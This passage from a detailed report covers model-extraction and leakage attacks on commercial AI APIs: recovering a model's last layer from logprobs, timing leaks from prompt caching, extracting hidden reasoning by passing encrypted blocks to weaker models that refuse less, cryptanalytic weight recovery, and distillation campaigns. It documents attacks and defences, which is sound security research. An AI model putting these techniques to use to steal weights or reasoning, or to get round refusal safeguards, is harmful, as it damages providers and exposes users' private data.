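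The method worked on a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64, but it soon becomes impractical for larger models. Mapping the flat space takes a number of complete lists proportional to $d$, but fitting the ellipse takes a number proportional to $d^2$, and the price grows slightly faster than $d^3$. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the data would have cost about $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, if its dimension was 4,650. For a model with 70 billion weights, sold at the price of gpt-4-turbo, it would have cost more than $16 million.

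The computing is harder still, because its running time grows with $d^6$. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolated from small cases on 64 processors and estimated that the 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years, though they said to treat that figure with caution. These barriers depend on the best method known in 2025, and a better algorithm might remove them. The researchers call the ellipse "forgery-resistant" rather than impossible to forge.

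They saw a use for this difficulty. A provider could give the ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user later complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check whether the logged scores lay on the ellipse. This check would reveal only the model's identity, and the provider would share only the few weights that the third party needs.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) extends the idea to interfaces that reveal much less. It shows that the order in which a model ranks its tokens, even without scores, is a signature that changes completely with any change to the weights. The paper defines forging as finding weights that would produce the same rankings, and proves that this is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers,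 a notoriously difficult problem. For both kinds of signature, it is still unknown whether someone could fake a single convincing output. The proof is also mildly good news for providers, although a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy for particular models.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI had already closed a related route in 2023, when it stopped letting customers request the logprobs of every token in the prompt as well as in the answer. A single such request would have yielded many score lists. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. According to the paper, these changes were similar to those it recommends.

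Every remedy on that list has a drawback. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but customers use it to control a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still block the attack. A provider could allow logprobs or logit bias but not both in one request, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive but would not stop it. It could also add noise to the scores, but that would make them less useful to everyone.

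A provider could limit the number of biased requests per prompt, but the limit must not depend on $d$, or it would reveal $d$. A customer could also evade the limit by spreading requests over many accounts, unless the provider counts all customers' requests together. Another proposal leaves the API unchanged and misleads the attacker about $d$. The provider widens the last layer with small extra weights fed by random noise, which barely affect the answers. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

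OpenAI seems to have stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs its API returns. A user who tested the API reported this in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Customers can still see the 20 most likely tokens. The same user found that the returned probabilities leave out some special tokens, such as the one that starts a function call, and that logit bias changed the generated text only when the request left two common sampling settings at their defaults. OpenAI has not confirmed this user's results in the thread.

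If the reports are accurate, the 2024 attack no longer works as published. It needs more than $d$ scores for the same prompt, or thousands for a large model. Twenty scores are too few to test anything, because almost any last layer with a dimension of 4,096 could have produced them from some hidden vector. The slower attack, which doesn't use logprobs, still needs a working logit bias and a way to see which token is most likely. Default sampling obscures the most likely token by drawing tokens at random. Carlini and colleagues cautioned that other settings might also leak scores, such as an unrestricted temperature, which controls how random the draw is.

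By October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues counted OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gave access to logprobs, and only for a few models and through workarounds. OpenAI's API reference page *Compact conversation*, from November 2026, still includes a logprobs field in its response format, but the field is empty in the example. The page also shows that OpenAI has been retiring most of the models in question. It announced shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and October 23, 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and it had already deprecated ada and babbage by the time the attack became public.

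### What response times reveal

Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker learns only the content of the answers. Response times can also reveal information, as Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* when they timed responses from 17 providers in September and October 2024.

The measured delays come from prompt caching. To process a prompt, the server computes intermediate results for each token. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, so providers save these results and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. The first token of the answer then arrives sooner.

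To detect this, the researchers sent prompts of 5,000 random letters. In one series each prompt was new, and in the other it began with the same text as a prompt they had sent shortly before. They compared 250 response times from each series and reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. A test cost at most about $8 for the chat models. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers, so one customer could in principle find out whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. The researchers also tried to reconstruct strangers' prompts token by token, but failed because one wrong guess ends the match and each attempt puts the attacker's own text into the cache.

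That mainly endangers customers' privacy, but one result concerned a model's design. OpenAI sells an embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into a list of numbers for searching and comparing, and had published nothing about its architecture. Embedding models have two main types. A decoder processes each token using only the tokens before it, so saved results for the start of a text remain valid whatever follows. An encoder uses the entire text to process each token, so changing the last word makes all the saved results useless.

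Gu and colleagues concluded that text-embedding-3-small is a decoder, assuming it uses the standard transformer architecture. The model responded faster when only the beginning of a text matched one sent earlier. It returned a different embedding when the ending changed, so the server was not just repeating a stored answer.

The researchers had to send the first text up to 25 times before they could detect any caching, which suggests that OpenAI spread requests at random over several servers with separate caches. Each number in the faster answers also differed by a tiny amount from the one in the normal answers, which may mean that the cache stores its contents at a lower precision.

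None of these leaks exposed weights, and the finding about the embedding model concerns a single architectural choice with two likely options. After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing that model's cache between organisations. This change protects other customers' prompts but doesn't hide the architecture, because a customer can run the same comparison using only their own prompts. To prevent that, a provider would have to turn off caching or artificially delay the fast answers. With a delay, caching would still save the provider computing time, but customers would lose the speed.

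Prompt caching is still widely used. OpenAI lets customers of its models from GPT-5.6 onwards mark where a reusable section of a prompt ends. Cached sections last 30 minutes by default, and API responses include the number of tokens that came from the cache. This reveals little about a chat model, since virtually all chat models are known to be decoders.

### Hidden reasoning that moved between models

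By 2026, the most valuable thing to leak through an API was the long chain of reasoning that current models write out before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold this raw reasoning from customers, partly because it would help competitors train imitations. It includes abandoned approaches and corrections that the final answer leaves out.

Customers still receive the reasoning in encrypted form. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) explains that a model's reasoning has to carry over from one request to the next, so the provider gives the customer a block of encrypted data, without the key, to send back with the next message.

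In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested how these blocks behave and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The API rejected any block he had altered but accepted old, unaltered blocks, even in a different conversation and under a different account. With OpenAI, he could also pass a block from one model to another.

In August, researchers turned this into an attack on all three companies, described in a paper that shares its title with Snyk's post. They gave an encrypted block from a strong model to a weaker model from the same company and got it to repeat the contents in plain text, without having to overcome the strong model's own safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, smaller models get less of the training that would make them refuse. The researchers also warned that attackers could use the technique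 to retrieve passwords and other private data from users' reasoning blocks. They had alerted the companies the month before, and each adjusted its API. An Anthropic spokesperson described the company's measures as short-term.

OpenAI's August measures stopped customers from replaying one model's reasoning to other models directly, but did not cover "compaction", an API feature that shortens a long conversation so that it takes up fewer tokens. Compaction ran on the model that had done the reasoning, and its result includes an encrypted item. OpenAI says this item carries the important earlier state and reasoning into the next request and is not meant for people to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security company Xint found a way to hide one model's reasoning inside such an item and have another model return it.

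Xint produced reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol and recovered it through the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The attack worked at every level of reasoning effort Xint tried. Xint discovered the flaw in August 2026. OpenAI fixed it on October 23 and paid a $6,000 reward, and Xint published its findings three days later.

The leak exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, which is an output like any other, but none of its weights. Nobody broke the cipher or obtained a key. Several models could decrypt the same reasoning, but only some of them tended to refuse to repeat it, so the reasoning was only as secure as the model most likely to reveal it. Allowing only the model that wrote each block of reasoning to decrypt it would remove that weakness, but customers could then no longer switch models in the middle of a conversation without losing the reasoning so far.

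It is unclear how much anyone gained from the flaw. Xint argued that it made large-scale distillation of OpenAI's best models possible, but did not report training a model on what it had extracted. Other people were trying to obtain the same material. Infosecurity Magazine notes that on September 30, while the compaction flaw was still open, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken up an effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models.

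Compaction remains available, including for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not publicly described its fix. In its November reference, OpenAI marks custom instructions for compacting a conversation as deprecated and warns that, on models from version 6.2 onwards, reusing items made with such instructions can cause the API to drop later reasoning. The reference does not connect this with Xint's discovery. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the two models that revealed the reasoning, are due to stay in service until January 14, 2027.

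## Could queries alone yield the whole model, or a working imitation?

Researchers have recovered every layer of some small neural networks just by querying them, but only the last layer of commercial language models. A competitor who wants only a model's abilities can train another model on its answers, which is easier than recovering its weights.

### Solving for a simple model

The easiest model to recover is a logistic classifier, which banks might use to estimate whether a borrower will repay. It takes $d$ input numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and turns the sum into a probability $p$:

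$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}},\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds, which anyone who sees $p$ can calculate. It is linear in the unknown weights, so each query gives one linear equation, and $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for the $d$ weights and the constant.

Three queries are enough to recover an entire logistic classifier with two inputs. Suppose its weights are 2 and −1 and its constant is 0.5. For the input $(0,0)$ it returns 0.622, whose log-odds equal the constant, 0.5. For $(1,0)$ it returns 0.924, whose log-odds are 2.5, and subtracting the constant gives the first weight, 2. For $(0,1)$ it returns 0.378, whose log-odds are −0.5, and the same subtraction gives the second weight, −1.

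In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used queries to extract models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service. Extracting one classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries, either attack would have cost less than a dollar.

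Returning only the predicted label, without a probability, makes a model harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies from labels alone that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Finding the kinks in a neural network

Neural networks aren't linear, but many simple ones consist of linear pieces. Their neurons apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with a single neuron:

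$$f(x_1,x_2)=3\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2-1)$$

The neuron is off and the output is flat where $2x_1-x_2$ is less than 1, and the output is a sloping plane everywhere else. An attacker who changes the input in small steps along a line will find a kink where the neuron switches on. There, the slope in the $x_1$ direction changes by 6 and the slope in the $x_2$ direction by 3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. If the attacker increases both inputs together, the slope changes by 3 rather than 9, so the two weights have opposite signs. The neuron's weights are therefore proportional to either $(2,-1)$ or $(-2,1)$.

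The overall scale of a neuron's weights doesn't matter, because the next layer can make up for it. The attacker does need the overall sign, but can't tell it from the kink. The functions $\max(0,u)$ and $\max(0,-u)$ have identical kinks and differ only by the straight line $u$, which other neurons in a larger network could supply, so finding the sign takes a separate step. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

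Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned this idea into a working attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). In under an hour, using about 3 million queries, they recovered a network of about 100,000 weights trained to read handwritten digits. On every possible input, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than one ten-millionth. They treat the problem as a kind of codebreaking. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs, and nobody designs neural networks to withstand one.

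The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input, and saw the full output, which the network calculated with 64-bit precision. The network also had only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). In deeper networks, finding the signs could require trying all $2^n$ combinations for a layer of $n$ neurons.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced that search with a much faster method and reported success on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights. But the experiment started with the sizes of the weights and recovered only their signs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*. In practice, nobody could recover the sizes beyond the third hidden layer. One earlier attack ran for 36 hours on the fourth layer of a small network and found only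 6 of its 16 neurons, even though the researchers had supplied the first three layers perfectly.

Liu and colleagues identified two reasons. Kinks from deeper layers can look as if they come from the layer under attack, and the equations for a deep layer often contain too little independent information to solve. After addressing both problems, they carried out the whole attack on two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using an ordinary desktop processor. The attack on the larger network took about 19 hours.

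They recovered more than 99% of the weights that affect the output, yet the copies were accurate on only about three quarters of possible inputs. Nearly all the weights of such a network are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and a single missing weight in a later layer can make a large share of the outputs wrong. Some of those later weights can't be found this way. If a neuron only switches while the neuron feeding it is off, its kinks contain no information about the weight between them. When the team doubled the width to 16 neurons, rounding errors built up until the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

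### Recovering a network from labels alone

A service that classifies images can withhold its scores and return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". An attacker can start with a dog image and a cat image and repeatedly halve the distance between them to find the point where the label flips. Many such points trace out the boundary between the two labels. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker can use the bends in the same way as the kinks.

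*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind, which handled a network of 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core. The time it needed to find the signs grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) offered a method whose running time grows more slowly. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that some neurons are on for almost every input, and that a single one can block the attack because the chance of finding the point where it switches off shrinks exponentially with depth. The paper also presented a workaround that infers the missing weights from the next layer.

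In September 2026, the same three researchers recovered trained networks from labels alone, with no inside information at any stage (Ito, Miura and Todo, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained to recognise digits or items of clothing. The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of inputs, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs. The attack used nearly all its queries to collect bends.

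| Attack | What the attacker saw | Hidden layers | Weights (approx.) | Queries (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | Full output | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues, digits | Full output | 8 of 8 neurons | 6,800 | 300 million |
| Liu and colleagues, colour photos | Full output | 8 of 8 neurons | 25,000 | 930 million |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Label only | 4 of 16 neurons | 13,500 | 5 billion |
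| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Label only | 6 of 16 neurons | 14,000 | 106 billion |

The network in the last row has two more hidden layers and only about 500 more weights, but attacking it took 20 times as many queries.

### How far this is from a large language model

These methods fail on a commercial language model for several reasons. The attacker can't change the input in tiny steps, because the API accepts only whole tokens. The API also returns tokens, which the server usually draws at random. Servers calculate at much lower precision than 64 bits, and rounding hides small changes in slope. The layers also aren't piecewise linear, because transformers multiply computed values by one another and mostly use smooth functions in place of ReLU. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote that any such function would defeat their attack.

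Size alone would make it impractical to recover a large model's weights through queries. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight under ideal conditions. At that rate, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, would take more than 80 trillion queries, about 400,000 times the traffic that Anthropic had linked to suspected distillation by September 2026. The label-only attacks need far more queries per weight.

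Recovery may still be possible, because most of the barriers are limits of particular methods, and researchers have been removing them quickly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) both drop the requirement that the attacker know the network's design. The second cites a paper from August 2026 on networks whose activation functions aren't piecewise linear. Defenders have had less success. Kurian and Aysu presented a training method as the first defence against these attacks, and in November 2026 *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) broke it.

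A provider can reasonably treat full recovery of a model through its API as out of reach for now, because known attacks fall far short of it, but no theorem rules it out.

An attacker may not need the original weights, because two networks with different weights can behave alike. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small networks by combining partly recovered weights with training on the original's labels. For the two smallest networks, the copies matched the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs, and agreement stayed high even in a version of the attack that got more of the signs wrong. For two larger image classifiers, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even with inside access to the originals in the early stages.

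### Training on the answers

In distillation, the developer of one model, the student, sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains the student to make the teacher's answers more likely. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training reduces

$$L=-\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. $L$ is large when the teacher's answer surprises the student and falls as the student learns to predict it.

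If the API also returned the teacher's probability $p_i$ for every possible token, the developer could replace each term of the sum with $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$, which teaches the student about all the alternatives at once. With text alone, the developer can still get this information but needs more answers, because the teacher picks token $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the text-only term averages out to the same value over many answers.

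The teacher can also grade answers and write training tasks. In its account of the campaigns against Claude, Anthropic describes prompts that had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. The grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student tries a task itself and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Other prompts produced tens of thousands of new tasks for such training.

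Distillation transfers the skills that the prompts exercise, and the student learns little about anything else. The student also has to be a capable model already. A developer normally trains it broadly first, in a huge run called pretraining, and uses the teacher's answers in the later stage that refines particular skills. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in earlier experiments typically performed well below their teachers.

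A US State Department cable from April 2026, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, similarly said that distilled models can look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks without matching its full performance. Safeguards don't automatically transfer either. A developer who collects only useful answers gives the student model no refusals to learn from, and Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

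### The campaigns against Claude

Most of the 16 million exchanges came from one of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by autonomous agents, tool use |

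Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronised patterns and shared payment methods. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material even when the real reasoning is hidden. Anthropic traced part of the traffic to named researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It described this evidence but did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

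By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In their advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the companies probably acted with their government's knowledge.

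The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official records. Researchers and companies openly described using American models to write training data, and Beijing encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The review shows that the practice is widespread, but it can't establish how much of any leading model's ability came from it.

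### The argument over Kimi K3

That question became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. K3 was the largest model yet whose developer had promised to publish the weights, and it came close to the best American models on several benchmarks. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection.

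The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already spoken of foreign models "stealing from our great companies" and threatened sanctions. He said US authorities were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's accusation "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

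The public evidence was thin. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude. It doesn't show how much K3 learned from that text or how the text got there, since people post Claude's answers all over the web. The government had also taken Fable off the market for part of June, which left Moonshot little time to query it before K3 came out. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

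Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, which favours a tough policy towards China, conceded that nobody knew how much of K3's advanced capabilities came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. That seems right, because a model can draw on both, and separating their effects would require training it again without the teacher's answers.

The word "stealing" also covers several acts. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal, and AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Opening accounts under false names and breaking a provider's terms of service are easier to condemn. When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

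### What the defences achieve, and for whom they are a nuisance

Providers try to stop distillers by checking who their customers are. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it has tightened verification for the educational, security research and start-up accounts that distillers most often abused. The extra checks burden students and small companies. Distillers get round the checks by buying access from resellers. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with other customers' ordinary requests. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, distillers' software also switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

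Rate limits do little against so many accounts, so a provider has to look for patterns across them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. A company processing its own records in bulk might produce similar traffic, and Anthropic has not said how many honest customers its detectors flag.

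Hiding the model's reasoning removes the most useful training material, but it also prevents customers from checking how the model reached an answer. Distillers have tried to recover the reasoning with prompts like DeepSeek's, and the compaction flaw offered another way. Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that OpenAI linked part of the extraction effort it broke up in September to people associated with Moonshot.

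Providers can also alter the model's answers. Anthropic says it is developing changes that would make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for customers. This is difficult because a good answer is useful to both customers and distillers. Distillers also test for such changes, using what the NSA, CISA and FBI call sophisticated quality evaluation. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, is less likely to harm anyone, but it can only help identify a copy after someone has trained it.

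Anthropic's February post lists its defences without measuring their effect. The best evidence that they work comes from anonymous sources. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The newspaper also reported that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot. A new US rule on overseas computing took effect that month, so the causes are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Feng that blocking distillation mainly affects updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs. Even if the accounts are accurate, they describe a delay of months.

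### What a locked file still protects

A developer can keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose its lead in the abilities it sells, because customers can train their own models on the outputs they receive. If a distiller publishes its own model, as Moonshot did with K3, other people can download it, and the original developer can't withdraw it.

Locking up the weights still makes a large difference. Someone who copies the file can run the complete model the same day, while a distiller can't begin until the model is available to query, and then has to pay for chips, pretraining and millions of answers to get a partial imitation. Because distillation depends on those answers, a developer that wants to keep a particular ability to itself has to restrict who can query the model, however well it guards the file.

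## Does a fine-tuning interface give more away than a chat interface?

Besides the model's answers, a customer who fine-tunes a model through an interface gets reports during training on how well the model is learning. Some services also let the customer download the small set of weights that the training produced. How much this reveals depends on who writes the training algorithm and which numbers the provider sends back.

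### Uploading examples

In the more traditional design, the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes how, in supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts with the answers the model should give and starts a job. OpenAI's servers then reduce the same loss $L$ that a distiller reduces when training a student.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, such as a program or another model, that scores answers. OpenAI's algorithm then reinforces the reasoning behind high-scoring answers. OpenAI recommends this method for difficult specialist work, such as medical diagnosis, and requires that expert graders agree on the ideal answer.

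Google's service works similarly. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer can set the number of passes over the examples, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Google advises leaving all three unchanged for the first job.

In both services, customers can't change the training algorithm, and they get back only a tuned model they can call and some training metrics. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* says this arrangement is great for anyone who wants exactly the algorithm the provider implemented, but inflexible for everyone else.

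### Writing the algorithm at home

In October 2025, Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, launched Tinker, which lets customers write the training algorithm themselves while the model stays on the company's servers. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* lists early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, who applied it to areas including theorem proving and chemistry.

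According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes an ordinary Python program that runs on a computer without AI chips. The program calls a few functions, and the servers do the heavy calculation.

| Function | What the customer sends | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Training text and a choice of loss | Runs the model, works out how each trainable weight affects the loss, and stores the result |
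| `optim_step` | Settings such as the learning rate | Uses the stored results to update the trainable weights |
| `sample` | A prompt | Generates text with the tuned model |
| `save_state` | A name | Saves the training so that it can resume later |

`forward_backward` stores gradients. A gradient has one number per weight, which shows how quickly the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Supervised fine-tuning alternates between calling `forward_backward` and `optim_step` until the loss stops falling. For reinforcement learning, the program first calls `sample`, then scores the answers on the customer's computer and includes the scores in the next `forward_backward` request.

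The customer can also invent a new loss. The obvious way to support this would be to send the customer's code to the server, but Tinker doesn't do that. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how it divides the calculation instead. The server runs the model and returns the logprob $\ell_t$ of each target token, meaning each token the customer wants to train on. The customer's computer calculates the loss from these logprobs, along with how quickly the loss changes as each one changes, and sends those rates back. The server does the rest, using the chain rule from calculus:

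$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\cdot\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta}$$

$\theta$ stands for the trainable weights. The customer's computer calculates the first factor, which needs no weights, and the server calculates the second, which needs all of them. One example in the documentation is a loss that sums the squared logprobs. If a training text has two target tokens with logprobs of −0.5 and −2, the loss is 4.25, and the customer's computer returns the rates −1 and −4. The server and the customer's computer each send one number per target token, and the gradients of the weights stay on the server. This takes 1.5 times as much calculation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long.

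This division improves security because no customer code runs on the machines that hold the weights. Wiz broke into Hugging Face and Replicate through models that contained code, a method that Tinker customers can't use. Redwood Research, which had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports, notes that somebody could still try to hack the servers, but considers them much easier to defend than weights that users can read directly.

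The returned logprobs are a weakness, however. Carlini and colleagues had to combine logit bias with another option of OpenAI's API to learn the scores of tokens outside the top five. With Tinker, the customer names the target tokens, and Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202* shows that even the standard supervised loss returns a logprob for each one. This gives nothing away on Tinker, because the weights of the models it serves are public. If a company offered the same interface to a secret model, a customer could collect the lists of scores needed to recover the model's last layer without logit bias.

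A provider could instead calculate all losses on its own servers and return only the total for each batch. That would make the service less useful to the researchers it is meant for, and the total would still leak some information, as Google found.

### A small file on top of a frozen one

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, the pairs of thin matrices that turn a frozen weight matrix $W$ into $W' = W + BA$. (In practice, as Thinking Machines specifies, the server also multiplies $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor.)

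Suppose $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the adapter has rank 16. Then $B$ has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain

$$2\times 8{,}192\times 16 = 262{,}144$$

numbers, while $W$ contains $8{,}192^2 = 67{,}108{,}864$. The adapter is about 0.4% of the size of the matrix it modifies. For a square matrix of width $d$ and an adapter of rank $r$, the share is $2r/d$, so adapters of the same rank are relatively smaller on larger models.

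The product $BA$ has at most 16 independent columns, so training can shift this layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. Thinking Machines believes that, even with this limit, LoRA still performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning.

Adapters also suit a provider that wants to keep one guarded copy of a model for many customers. Redwood Research points out that the server can process different users' training requests together, because they all share $W$. Google also uses adapters for its reinforcement fine-tuning, which lets it reuse the systems that already serve the untuned model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

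### What a downloaded adapter reveals

OpenAI and Google run tuned models on their own servers, while Tinker also lets customers download their adapters. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes a separate save function that produces files customers can download through temporary links.

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 502* shows what such a download contains, using the open model Qwen3.5-4B. The converted adapter consists of a short settings file and 146 megabytes of matrices. The full model has about four billion weights and would take up roughly 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The adapter's small size makes it convenient to download, but would also make a customer's private adapter much faster to steal than the base model.

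An adapter reveals a lot about its model's design. The number of rows in $B$ and the number of columns in $A$ are the dimensions of $W$. Anyone with the adapter can therefore read off the hidden dimension, which Carlini and colleagues had to work out from queries. Multiplying the two dimensions of each adapted matrix and adding the products gives the total number of weights in those matrices. If the adapter covers most of the model, this total is close to the size of the whole model.

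The settings file also lists the kinds of matrices that the adapter modifies. For Qwen3.5-4B it lists 13, including two separate sets for attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. This suggests that the model mixes two types of attention layer. Such details are public for an open model, but the developer of a secret model might consider this design choice valuable.

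The adapter does not contain $W$. In a tiny example with rank 1, let

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\\0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone who has $B$ and $A$ knows that training raised the top left weight by 0.1, but not whether it went from 0.3 to 0.4 or from −5 to −4.9. They also can't run the model without $W$, so the adapter is of no use to them on its own.

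An adapter does carry some indirect information about $W$, because the server calculated it with the help of the secret weights. Let $G$ be the gradient for the full matrix. By the chain rule, and leaving aside the scaling factor, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=B^{\top}G.$$

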